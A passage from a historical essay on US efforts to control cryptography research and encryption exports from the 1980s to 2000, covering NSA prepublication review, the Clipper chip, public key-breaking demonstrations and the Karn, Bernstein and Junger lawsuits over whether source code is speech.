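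A later figure suggests that objections may not have been quite so rare. In 1989 an NSA spokeswoman, Cynthia Beck, told the *New York Times* that the agency approved about 93 percent of the papers it received (Markoff 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*). If the other 7 percent all drew objections, and the same rate applied to the first 500 papers, about 35 of those would have drawn objections. But Beck was describing a programme that covered company papers as well as academic ones, so the two sets of figures may not be comparable.

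ACM (1994) concluded that there had been "no long-term chilling effects" on research, and the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) repeated the finding. The two reports are not independent, because the National Research Council cited the ACM report, which Landau co-wrote, and the ACM report cited Landau's 1988 article. Landau's 1983 article provides a little separate evidence. The number of cryptology proposals to the NSF had risen by 10 percent, the same as in other areas of theoretical computer science. Researchers were evidently not abandoning the field, although the figure does not show whether they were avoiding particular subjects.

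On balance, the record shows that the NSA used its influence sparingly, and it gives no reason to think the scheme did much damage. It also cannot show that the scheme protected anything. The published accounts do not describe the few papers the agency wanted changed or the work researchers withheld, so outsiders cannot tell whether others soon made the same discoveries.

### Inman's proposal for other sciences

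Davida's fear that the scheme would spread soon proved justified. By February 1982 Inman was deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency. In *Classifying Science*, published in *Aviation Week*, Inman (1982) cited the study group as a model for a system that would cover other fields, namely computer hardware and software, electronics, lasers, crop projections and manufacturing procedures.

He suggested that peer review should also consider whether research could harm the nation, both before the work began and before it was published. This went much further than the study group, which had covered only finished manuscripts. He wrote that any system should include quick appeals and compensation, and should not restrict research unreasonably. He also warned that the government might overreact if serious harm occurred before such a system existed.

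When critics said that the government had not made its case, Inman answered much as he had in 1980. Officials could not publish their evidence, he said, but committees of Congress could examine it in private. He also accused scientists of inconsistency for accepting limits on publishing from companies that paid for their research. But a scientist can turn down a company's money and its conditions, whereas Inman's review would have applied to people who had made no agreement with the government.

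William Carey, the executive officer of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, replied in the same issue. He read the proposal as a demand that scientists accept open-ended censorship or have Congress impose it, and he predicted that officials would search research proposals for key words and issue secrecy orders based on those words alone. If there was a case for treating cryptology like atomic weapons research, he wrote, the government should argue it before Congress. Even the atomic secrecy law had not stopped other countries from learning to make nuclear weapons. Carey preferred "security by achievement" to "security by concealment", meaning that the United States should rely on making discoveries faster than its rivals.

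Inman's article also considered the needs of defenders. He acknowledged that there was a business market for encryption, but he called academic and commercial research redundant to the government's work of protecting its own communications. By that measure, a paper's benefit to a bank would count for little against the risk of helping a foreign army.

Meanwhile, officials used their existing powers more aggressively. According to Pierce, in August 1982 three government departments forced the withdrawal of more than 100 unclassified papers from an optical engineering symposium in San Diego by threatening penalties under the arms rules.

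### The Academies' answer and the 1985 directive

The National Academies, which advise the government on science, had appointed a panel to study the wider dispute. The panel heard from Hellman and Rivest, and its 1982 report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, included Wallerstein's history of the cryptography scheme as an appendix. According to the National Research Council's summary, the panel concluded that a policy of security through secrecy would chill research and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm national security. It recommended limits on the use of contract clauses to control scientific information.

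Wallerstein left open whether the cryptography scheme could work in other fields, but he listed the conditions that had helped it. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and very few papers caused trouble. The NSA also understood the mathematics and used it every day. Other sciences lacked these features, so officials would find it far harder to judge how any single paper affected national security. This is a serious objection to Inman's list, because no agency had the skill and direct interest in crop projections or manufacturing that the NSA had in cryptography.

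President Reagan's first response put more responsibility on researchers. His executive order of April 1982 required people working under federal grants to protect any results that they themselves believed needed classification. National Security Decision Directive 189, which he signed on 21 September 1985, gave universities a clearer rule. The products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control over federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, the government was to classify it. Officials could not otherwise restrict unclassified results unless a statute allowed them to.

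This was an improvement by the legitimacy test because an official who wanted secrecy had to use a formal procedure and take responsibility for the decision. However, the exception for statutes left the arms export and invention secrecy laws in place, and the definition of fundamental research excluded proprietary work by companies. Two cases later in the decade fell under these exceptions.

### The secrecy order on Adi Shamir's work

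In 1986 Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, worked with Uriel Feige and Amos Fiat at the Weizmann Institute in Israel to develop a method of proving identity. It used a zero-knowledge proof, which lets people prove that they know a secret, such as an access code, without revealing any of it. A shop could use the method to check that a credit card was genuine, without a dishonest shopkeeper getting any information to copy.

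The three applied for an American patent in July. Their application mentioned potential military uses, so the Patent Office had to show it to the defence agencies. On 6 January 1987, at the US Army's request, the office ordered them to keep the work secret. They also had to warn every American they had told about it and name every foreigner they had told. By then they had given talks in Israel, Europe and the United States, including one at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Berkeley. The inventors were foreigners who had done the work in Israel with Israeli funding.

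Shamir wrote to the organisers of a conference where the paper was to be presented, and word spread. Computer scientists and a *New York Times* reporter telephoned the NSA. Within two days the Patent Office withdrew the order. Shamir believed that the NSA had intervened and later thanked its staff in public, but the agency would not comment. Landau thought the order would probably have been lifted anyway, since Defense Department spokesmen said that the Army's reviewers had not known the inventors' nationality or that the work was already public.

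If the NSA did help, its contact with academics through the review scheme had done some good, because its cryptologists had knowledge that the Army's reviewers lacked. Landau still argued against making the NSA the only reviewer of such patents, because the Army might be more reasonable in another case.

### Ralph Merkle's paper

By 1989 Merkle, who had stood on stage while Hellman presented his work in 1977, was a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. His paper, "A Software Encryption Function", described two new ciphers and a method of checking whether a file has been altered. Few computers then had encryption hardware, and DES was designed for special chips. Merkle estimated that it ran 5 to 10 times slower in software than an equally secure cipher designed for software. He also thought its 56-bit key was too short and could be lengthened with almost no drawback.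 The paper therefore offered ordinary computer users cheaper and possibly stronger protection.

Xerox said it had given the paper to government officials while applying for a licence to export a computer program. Xerox executives told Markoff that NSA officials had said they preferred the company not to publish the paper, but the NSA said it had no record of reviewing it. William Spencer, Xerox's vice president for research, insisted that the company had made a business decision and that pressure from the NSA had nothing to do with it.

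John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, had obtained a copy of the paper from one of the people Merkle had asked for comments. On 13 July 1989 he posted *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (Gilmore 1989) on Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups. He wrote that Merkle had telephoned to say Xerox would not let him submit the paper to a journal, and that the story was that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from Xerox. Gilmore offered printed copies for $10 and argued that the paper now counted as published information, which needed no export licence, because anyone could buy it. About 20 minutes later he posted the full text.

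The paper reached more than 8,000 sites worldwide. Xerox decided not to sue, and Gilmore faced no criminal charges. Merkle told the sites that he disagreed with what Gilmore had done, although Gilmore had written that Merkle wanted the work released. Both accounts could be true, since Merkle may have wanted to publish through a journal with his employer's consent.

The arrangement failed both the legitimacy test and the leakage test. If Xerox's account is right, the paper reached the government through an export application rather than through the voluntary scheme, so Merkle was not promised an explanation and had no committee to appeal to. The NSA denied any part in the decision, and Xerox said it was nobody else's business. Inman had argued that scientists should accept limits from the government because they accepted them from companies. Here a company may have presented the government's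 wishes as its own, which would have left Merkle with nobody to challenge. The paper also stayed out of public view only as long as everyone with a copy agreed to keep it private.

### How the scheme ended

Inman recalled that researchers used the review process for a decade before it "fell apart" because of the explosion of uses for cryptography. But ACM reported in 1994 that the two-year experiment was still running after fourteen years, and the National Research Council described it as still in effect in 1996. Both accounts could be accurate if the NSA never formally closed the scheme but authors gradually stopped relying on it. Inman's explanation fits the conditions that Wallerstein had listed. Review suited a field of a few dozen colleagues who wrote papers much better than it suited programmers, who could send working code to thousands of computers without submitting a manuscript to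 anyone.

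## 1991 to 1999: export licences, weakened keys and key escrow

Prepublication review dealt with papers, but in the 1990s most people who used encryption got it inside software, whose export the government controlled through licences. No law limited the encryption that Americans could use within the United States. The licence rules affected them anyway, because American technology companies made about half their sales abroad and preferred to sell one version of a product everywhere. The fullest account of the system is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress requested in 1993.

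### How a software maker got a licence

Like the cipher machines of the 1970s, software that kept messages secret was on the munitions list and needed a State Department licence for sale abroad. The department relied heavily on the NSA's advice. Officials could take as long as they liked and could refuse on the broad ground of the national interest. They did not have to give reasons, some of which were classified, and no court or independent body could review a refusal.

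Companies therefore tried to get their products moved to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses, where the government reviewed each product only once. The Commerce Department had to decide within 120 days and consider whether foreigners could already buy something equivalent. A judge could review its decision. Products that only checked passwords or detected tampering moved to this list automatically, as did those built solely for banking.

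In 1992 the government and the Software Publishers Association agreed on a similar shortcut for mass-market software. A program qualified if it used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with a 40-bit key. The State Department sent the company test data and a key, and if the company returned the correct encrypted result, the program moved to the Commerce list. The National Research Council could find no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise. The State Department had published the detailed conditions in a newsletter, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

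The NSA said that the government approved nearly all applications, usually within weeks. Companies replied that they never applied for products that officials had said in preliminary talks would fail, and that these talks could take far longer than the formal review. Both accounts could be true, because the number of refusals does not measure how much people held back. The same applied to the papers that researchers sent to the NSA in the 1980s. Some companies would criticise the system only in confidence, for fear that officials would treat their next application badly. This arrangement did poorly on the legitimacy test. The State Department had clear lawful authority, but applicants could not learn the reasons for a refusal or safely complain about it.

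### What 40 bits and 56 bits were worth

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key, the length used in DES, has 2¹⁶ (65,536) times as many, or about 72 quadrillion. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attacked a 40-bit key with a single $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, trying every 40-bit key takes 15 days and trying every 56-bit key takes about 2,750 years. On average, an attacker finds the right key halfway through.

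Researchers and volunteers broke keys of both lengths in public during the 1990s, mostly to show that the export limits were too low.

| Date | Key | Who and with what | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40-bit | Damien Doligez, a French researcher, with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
| January 1996 | 40-bit | A student with one $83,000 computer | 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40-bit | Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, with about 250 university computers | 3.5 hours |
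| June 1997 | 56-bit | Volunteers with thousands of ordinary computers | 96 days |
| February 1998 | 56-bit | distributed.net, a larger volunteer network | 39 days |
| July 1998 | 56-bit | The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, with a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56-bit | The same machine together with distributed.net | 22 hours |

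The Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine tested about 88 billion keys a second. It cost about three times as much as the student's computer but was about 100,000 times as fast because its chips did nothing except test DES keys. It could have tried every 40-bit key in under 13 seconds.

These results undermined a forecast in the National Research Council's 1996 report that DES would probably be "good enough" for most uses for another decade. The forecast was based on the view that only very well-funded and determined organisations could afford to search through 56-bit keys. Two years later a non-profit group did it for the price of a house. DES was still good enough against casual thieves, who had no such machine, but a large criminal gang or a company spying on a rival could have afforded one, and a foreign intelligence service certainly could.

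### Weaker encryption at home

Netscape, maker of the most popular web browser of the time, offered one version for download and sold another in shops. The downloadable version had only the exportable 40-bit encryption because foreigners could download it too. The shop version could use 128-bit keys, but far more Americans used the download because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped a version of the Windows NT operating system worldwide with 40-bit encryption. Americans could replace the encryption module with a stronger one, but the National Research Council expected that many would not.

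Writing a second version of a program cost little, but marketing and supporting it for years cost much more, so companies often sold only the version they could export. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which supported the controls, acknowledged that they might have slowed the sale of encryption in the United States.

American businesses also lost protection abroad. Intruders apparently copied papers and computer files at one multinational company's support office in China. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the office did not easily qualify for the stronger encryption that the government usually allowed American firms to use overseas, because a Chinese company owned the site. The controls failed the defender test in cases like this one. Researchers found further damage from the short keys long after the rules had changed.

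### PGP

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. He hurried because the Senate was considering a bill that urged makers of communications equipment to ensure that the government could read messages when the law allowed it. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. From 1992 PGP used a Swiss cipher with a 128-bit key, so part of the technology that American rules restricted from export to Europe had been invented there.

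In early 1993 federal investigators began to examine whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. The case lasted three years and depended on the meaning of "export", which officials had never properly defined. If someone put a program on an American website and a foreigner downloaded it, it was unclear which of them had exported it, and the National Research Council could find no formal document that settled the question. In a letter to a lawyer in March 1994, the State Department suggested that a site could either admit only computers in the United States and Canada or keep the software in a directory whose name changed every few minutes, beside a notice saying that it was for American and Canadian use. The letter gave no formal protection to anyone else. Prosecutors dropped the case against Zimmermann in January 1996 without bringing charges or explaining why.

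While the investigation was still open, MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable form of the program, as a book. Under the export rules, anyone could post a printed book overseas, but the same code on a disk needed a licence. When Zimmermann's company released a newer version in 1997, it printed that code too, and volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages and rebuilt the program. The different treatment of paper and disks became an important issue in the lawsuits over whether code counts as speech.

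The attempt to keep PGP inside the United States had failed the leakage test before the investigation began. The three-year investigation put pressure on one programmer and may have deterred others, but it could not reverse the program's spread abroad.

### The case for government access

Officials had serious reasons for wanting to limit encryption. With legal authority, police could open mail, tap telephones and inspect bank records, but unbreakable encryption would let a suspect defeat even a search that a judge had approved. The National Research Council accepted that this would seriously impair some prosecutions.

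Intelligence agencies gathered much of their general intelligence by scanning huge volumes of unencrypted messages and picking out the interesting ones. If most people encrypted their messages, even with short keys, an agency would have to break each one before it knew whether the message was worth reading. So the NSA worried about how widely people used encryption as well as how strong it was.

There was also evidence that foreign targets changed their behaviour when they learned what Americans could read. In 1986 the press reported that the United States had deciphered Libyan messages about the bombing of a Berlin discotheque in which an American soldier died. Libya then changed its codes and bought advanced equipment from a Swiss firm, which a senior American official called one of the damaging results of the disclosure. The case shows that intelligence can be lost quickly, but it is weaker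 evidence for controlling commercial software, because Libya reacted to news of a particular American success and could buy replacement equipment in Switzerland.

Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that new technology would reduce their ability to intercept communications in the long run. The controls were meant to delay this loss, and officials did not expect to stop the spread of encryption. Delay is a more modest aim than secrecy, and the fairest way to judge the policy is by whether it achieved that delay.

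### The Clipper chip

In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls with DES. Officials feared that a mass market for such devices would make wiretaps useless. On 16 April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed around a secret cipher called Skipjack. Its 80-bit key had about 17 million times as many possible values as a DES key, but the government could obtain a copy of what it needed to decrypt a call. The system worked as follows:

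1. Each chip contained a serial number and its own permanent key. Two government agencies each held one part of that key, and neither part was any use alone.
2. When two people started a call, their devices agreed on a temporary key for that call.
3. Each chip also sent a short block of data containing the temporary key, which it had encrypted with its permanent key, along with its serial number and a checksum, a number used to verify that the block was valid.
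4. Police with authority for a wiretap read the serial number, obtained both parts of the chip's permanent key from the agencies, recovered the temporary key and decrypted the call.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to use the chip's encryption without the key escrow. A receiving chip worked only if it was sent a block of data with a valid checksum, but the checksum was only 16 bits long, so a random block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could try random blocks on their own chip until one was accepted, then send that block in place of the real one, leaving the police with nothing useful. On the prototype card that Blaze tested, each attempt took 38 milliseconds, so finding a block took about 42 minutes on average. That was too slow for most telephone calls but practical for email.

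Blaze's method did not let anyone read another person's messages, and criminals could already evade the system by first encrypting a message with different software. The flaw mattered mainly because it showed a drawback of keeping the design secret. The government had let a few outside experts review the system, but most specialists could not study Skipjack, and the flaw became public only when Blaze tested the hardware.

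Buyers had other reasons to refuse the chip. The National Research Council pointed out that companies sometimes need to recover stored files after losing a key, but have little need to recover old telephone calls. Escrow also gave thieves and corrupt officials another way to get the keys. Some critics feared that a later government could make the voluntary scheme compulsory once it was in place. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy a telephone whose keys the American government held.

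Almost all the written comments the government received opposed the plan, but it adopted Clipper as a voluntary federal standard in February 1994. *Codes, Keys and Conflicts* (Landau, Kent and colleagues, 1994) came from a panel that included the NSA official who coordinated the agency's technical work on escrow, a Justice Department prosecutor, Whitfield Diffie and a civil-liberties lawyer. The panel could not agree on whether the standard was appropriate. Its members thought the dispute was partly about costs nobody could yet measure, but even more about how to weigh protection from criminals against protection from eavesdroppers, including the government.

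Officials overrode the comments, but nobody had to buy the chip, so the public had a more effective veto than any applicant for an export licence. AT&T put Clipper into its telephone device, but it never sold widely outside government.

### Counting foreign products

Critics of the export controls argued that foreigners could buy encryption elsewhere. To test this, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, updated a survey that had been running since 1993. They posted requests for information on mailing lists and newsgroups, read trade publications and searched the web. They found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 of the products found used ciphers stronger than DES.

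The survey also described Brokat, a German company that entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. By 1998 it had half the European market, although encryption brought in a tenth or less of its revenue. If Brokat was typical, the controls were costing American companies sales of much more than encryption.

The count is good evidence that strong ciphers were available abroad, but weak evidence of how many people used them. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned for looser controls, paid for part of the research. The researchers judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones, but they relied largely on what companies published. When the National Research Council examined brochures and manuals for some of the products in the earlier survey, it found several products with dangerous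 flaws, such as a British program that accepted a one-character key. The Council did not think comparable American products were better on average.

Availability also mattered less than convenience. Most people used whatever encryption came with their word processor, browser or email program, and very few foreign companies made general products with encryption built in. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had therefore significantly slowed the use of encryption worldwide. It added that the controls could not affect major powers, which designed their own ciphers. It also noted that the low use of encryption inside the United States suggested that many people did not care about security. Companies also had legal ways around the rules. The American company RSA Data Security, for example, announced a partnership in which Chinese government scientists would develop new encryption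 software.

Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the 1999 survey in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*. They collected about 600 products by asking readers of a popular security blog and newsletter, then added others from Wikipedia, app stores and web searches. They found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. Of the foreign products, 44 percent were free and 34 percent had source code that anyone could copy. The foreign total was lower than in 1999, but both surveys were incomplete, and the researchers called their figures lower bounds.

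Schneier and colleagues wrote that the 1999 survey showed that export controls did nothing to reduce the availability of encryption around the world. That goes too far, because the survey could not count the products that would have existed without the controls. Their own results support the narrower conclusion that a criminal who distrusts American products can easily switch to a foreign one.

The evidence suggests that the controls did not keep strong encryption from anyone determined to have it. They did delay its arrival in everyday software, which helped the NSA and left users who did not seek out encryption less protected.

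### The National Research Council's study

The committee that wrote the 1996 report was well placed to test the government's claim that outsiders could not understand the issue without seeing secrets, because 13 of its 16 members had full security clearances and received classified briefings. The members included a retired NSA official, a former attorney general, technology executives and Martin Hellman. Their report quoted Inman's 1982 argument that officials could not publish their evidence.

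The 13 concluded that the secret details mattered to officials deciding what to do in a particular case, but were "not particularly relevant" to the larger questions of policy. For example, an official dealing with a foreign country needs to know what that country's spies are doing, while someone deciding whether banks should have strong encryption only needs to know that some foreign governments will be hostile. The committee published its whole report, with no classified annex.

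This was a better check than the Public Cryptography Study Group had managed in 1981 without clearances. The committee could not be sure that agencies had told it everything. But it reasoned that the agencies had every incentive to present their strongest case, and members who had worked with them heard nothing that contradicted their own experience. After the committee's conclusion, officials could no longer end a general argument about encryption by saying that their critics would agree if they knew more, though some secrets may still have been necessary.

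The National Research Council judged that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and made these main recommendations:

- No law should ban the manufacture, sale or use of any kind of encryption inside the United States.
- Congress and the executive branch should make policy through open debate.
- The government should relax export controls gradually but keep some of them. It should make 56-bit DES easy to export, and allow stronger products for approved companies that agreed to hand over decrypted information when they received a lawful request.
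- The government should try key escrow in its own work before promoting it to others.
- Congress should consider making it a crime to use encrypted communications with the intent to commit a federal crime.

The committee wanted to keep some controls to give the intelligence agencies time to adapt. It also warned that if the government moved too slowly, foreign companies might take the market, leaving the United States with less influence over encryption than it would have had under a milder policy.

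The Clinton administration accepted part of this advice. On 15 November 1996 the president ordered commercial encryption moved from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department (the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* also describes this change). Under the new rules, a company could export products with keys of any length after a single review if the products let the authorities recover the key. For two years it could also export 56-bit products without that feature if it submitted a plan to develop products that had it. The committee had wanted 56-bit products to be easy to export without that condition. The administration instead used permission to export them as an incentive for companies to build key escrow, which the public had rejected in Clipper.

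In September 1998, two months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke a DES key in 56 hours, the administration dropped that condition for 56-bit products. By then the limit protected very little, and researchers were challenging the licence rules in court.

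## 1994 to 2000: the lawsuits over publishing encryption code

In the 1990s, an engineer, a graduate student and a law professor each asked the government whether they could publish encryption source code, and each sued over the answer. They argued that the licence rules violated the First Amendment, as Harmon had concluded at the Justice Department in 1978. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before any of the three cases had produced a final judgment against the rules, so the courts did not settle that "code is speech", although campaigners often say they did.

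### Two ways to judge a licence rule

The outcome of each case depended on which of two Supreme Court tests the judges applied to source code. The stricter test is for prior restraints, such as rules that make people get a licence before they speak. Judge Betty Fletcher explained in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) that the Supreme Court distrusts such rules because people may censor themselves to please the licensing official, and because outsiders can't easily tell when an official is abusing the power.

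A licence scheme for speech must therefore give officials a definite standard for refusing. It must also include safeguards that the Supreme Court set out in a 1965 film censorship case. Officials must decide within a short, fixed time, and a judge must be able to review a refusal promptly. The censor, not the speaker, must go to court and prove that the restriction is justified, although judges disagree about whether this last safeguard always applies.

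Anyone affected by such a scheme can challenge the rule itself without first applying for a licence, which lawyers call a facial challenge. Otherwise, people who were too frightened to apply could never sue. But the rule must be closely connected to expression. Judges do not treat building codes as censorship, even though a city could refuse a newspaper a permit for a new printing plant in order to punish it.

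The milder test comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. It applies when the government regulates conduct that also expresses something. The government wins if it has the power to make the rule, the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and it restricts expression no more than that interest requires. If exporting code is conduct, officials can satisfy this test without deadlines or judicial review.

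Courts can uphold even a prior restraint if publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. Harmon had found no First Amendment challenge to the Atomic Energy Act in 1978, but one came the next year. A federal judge in Wisconsin ordered *The Progressive*, a political magazine, not to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author had used unclassified sources. The judge feared that wrongly ruling for the magazine could help cause a nuclear war. About six months later, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from another amateur researcher that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. A statute and a judge had backed the injunction, but it failed the leakage test, and no appeals court ever decided whether it was constitutional.

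The arms rules had weaker support. Pierce argued in 1984 that they did not qualify for the national security exception, mainly because he doubted that Congress had authorised them to restrict publications. The government did not claim the exception when it defended its encryption rules against Bernstein.

### Karn: the book and the diskette

In February 1994 Phil Karn, an American engineer, asked the State Department whether it controlled the export of *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several ciphers. Officials replied within three weeks that they did not control the book. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and they told him that it was a munition. He appealed twice within the department, lost the second appeal in June 1995, and sued that September.

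The Arms Export Control Act barred judges from reviewing the government's decision to put an item on the munitions list. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia therefore dismissed Karn's claim that the decision was arbitrary. Both sides agreed that the act could not block Karn's constitutional claims.

Karn argued that the diskette was speech because people could read the code and learn from it, and because the code included comments that a computer ignores. He added that the restriction achieved nothing, since foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet, and the NSA could break some of the ciphers. The government answered that it wanted to stop the spread of products that helped foreign targets hide their messages, and that it had no objection to the ideas on the diskette.

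Richey assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment covered the code and its comments, but he applied the *O'Brien* test because the government's reason for the rule had nothing to do with ideas. He would not examine whether controlling the diskette did any good, writing that judges should leave that foreign policy judgment to the president. He also found it rational to treat the book and the diskette differently, because Karn had conceded that using the code from the book took more time and effort.

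The extra effort was only some typing or scanning, and Richey did not ask whether such a short delay helped the NSA. Under his approach, a court could never count leakage against a control, no matter how easily foreigners obtained the restricted material.

Karn appealed, but President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department before the appeals court could rule, and the judges sent the case back in 1997. Karn applied again under the new rules and got the same answer. The department told him that it controlled source code "for its functional capacity rather than for any possible informational value".

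Karn (1999), in *The Applied Cryptography Case*, reported that Judge Louis Oberdorfer, who took over the case after Richey died, had granted a hearing on the evidence that February. The government might have had to answer the factual questions that Richey had declined to ask, but the new rule of January 2000 came first. In a later version of *The Applied Cryptography Case*, Karn wrote that he let the court dismiss the lawsuit as moot. He found this less satisfying than winning, but said that for all practical purposes he had got everything he wanted.

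### Bernstein: a student's cipher

Daniel Bernstein wrote a cipher program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, partly to criticize the export rules. The rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn a file into a short code from which nobody can work out the original. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd because anyone could build a cipher around a hash function, and Snuffle showed how. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so the program could not encrypt anything until somebody added one.

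In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish his work on Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. Officials told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence to export the source code, his academic paper about it or a set of instructions in English. He exchanged letters with them but could not establish how far the rules reached. Only after he sued in February 1995 did the department say, that June, that the rules did not restrict the paper. He had believed for almost three years that he needed permission to publish it.

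Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech. This was the first such ruling, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. That December she held that the arms rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, but Clinton had already moved regulation of encryption to the Commerce Department. Bernstein added the department to his lawsuit, and in August 1997 Patel struck down its rules too. She found that they singled out encryption software and directly regulated a whole field of applied research. She ordered officials not to enforce them against people who published or discussed Snuffle, but suspended the order while the government appealed.

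The Commerce Department's rules treated posting encryption software on the internet as an export if foreigners could reach it, unless the person posting it took precautions to keep them out. Other software escaped control if it was publicly available, came from fundamental research or was already on sale abroad, but these exceptions did not cover encryption software. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel upheld Patel's decision by two votes to one. Fletcher, writing for the majority, compared the licence system with the safeguards that the Supreme Court requires.

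| What the Supreme Court requires | What the Commerce Department's rules provided |
|---|---|
| A definite standard for refusing a licence | Officials decided whether an export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests" |
| A decision within a short, fixed time | 90 days, but no limit once officials had referred the application to the president, and internal appeals only "within a reasonable time" |
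| Prompt review by a judge | None |
| The censor goes to court and proves the case | The panel did not need to decide whether this applied |

The government's main defence was that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without conveying any information to the user. Fletcher answered that people write source code partly for other people to read, since a computer cannot run it until a program called a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that the machine executes. She also rejected the idea that speech loses constitutional protection if it has any practical function. Computers would soon respond to spoken commands, she wrote, and that should not give officials the power to license speech.

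Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics like Bernstein used source code to express ideas, but he thought most people wanted it only to protect their messages, so he saw exporting it as more like supplying a machine than making a speech. He pointed out that the rules let people publish articles containing source code on paper. He would have let Bernstein argue that officials had violated his own rights, but not challenge the rule as a whole.

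Fletcher and Nelson disagreed about whether to classify source code by what most users do with it or by what researchers do with it. Nelson was probably right about most users. Fletcher had the stronger answer in this case, because the rule covered researchers as well as software sellers and had obstructed Bernstein's research for years. Bernstein had also submitted statements from many experts about how cryptographers use source code, and the government had offered nothing to rebut them.

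Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow. The panel expressed no view on whether object code counts as expression, and she wrote that much software surely does not. She found fault with the procedure, so the Commerce Department could probably have tried again with new rules that included a clear standard, firm deadlines and access to a judge. Harmon had suggested something similar in 1978.

She also wrote that criminals, neighbours and governments could all intercept electronic messages, and that encryption offered ordinary people a way to recover some of their lost privacy. The panel did not base its decision on this point, but it was unusual for judges to acknowledge that controls on publication could harm the people who needed protection.

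The third judge, Myron Bright, joined Fletcher's opinion but wrote separately that he saw the validity of Nelson's view and suggested that the Supreme Court might review the case. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit's judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel. Their order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), also withdrew the May opinion, which therefore set no precedent. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Patel without deciding it.

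Bernstein continued his lawsuit because he thought the new rules were still too burdensome. According to a press release from Bernstein, which the reporter McCullagh (2002) shared in *DOJ says Bernstein encryption case is moot, should be dismissed*, a Justice Department lawyer, Tony Coppolino, told Patel in October 2002 that the government would not enforce the rules against cryptographers working together at conferences. Coppolino also promised to treat assembly language, a form of code close to what the machine runs, as source code.

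Patel dismissed the case in 2003. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse dates her ruling to July, but *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly* (McCullagh, 2003) reported it in October. She said Bernstein could return if he faced a serious threat of enforcement. His lawyers complained that the government had repeatedly changed the rules to derail the lawsuit. The timing fits their complaint, although the changes also gave researchers most of what they wanted. The result was mixed by the legitimacy test. Bernstein could challenge the licence system, and officials retreated when he did, but after eight years he still had no final ruling on whether the system had been lawful.

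### Junger: a law professor's website

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. He worried that the rules might prevent him from accepting foreign students, according to the ACLU of Ohio's case summary, *Junger v. Daley*. He also wanted to post on his website some encryption programs he had written, to show students how computers work.

In June 1997 Junger asked the Commerce Department whether several items needed an export licence. Officials decided that four of his five programs did. They said that he could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper, but that an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained the controlled code. Junger did not apply for a licence and instead challenged the rules in court.

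Peter Junger argued that source code was protected speech, and the government answered that it was controlling what the programs did. In 1998 Judge James Gwin agreed with the government. He thought people nearly always exported encryption source code to transfer its function, not to communicate ideas. Judge Thomas Nelson relied on this reasoning a year later in his dissent in Bernstein v. Department of Justice.

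On 4 April 2000, a unanimous Sixth Circuit panel reversed Gwin's decision in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce*. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. They compared it with a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. They said that code's function does not remove this protection, but that courts should consider the function when deciding how far the government can regulate the code.

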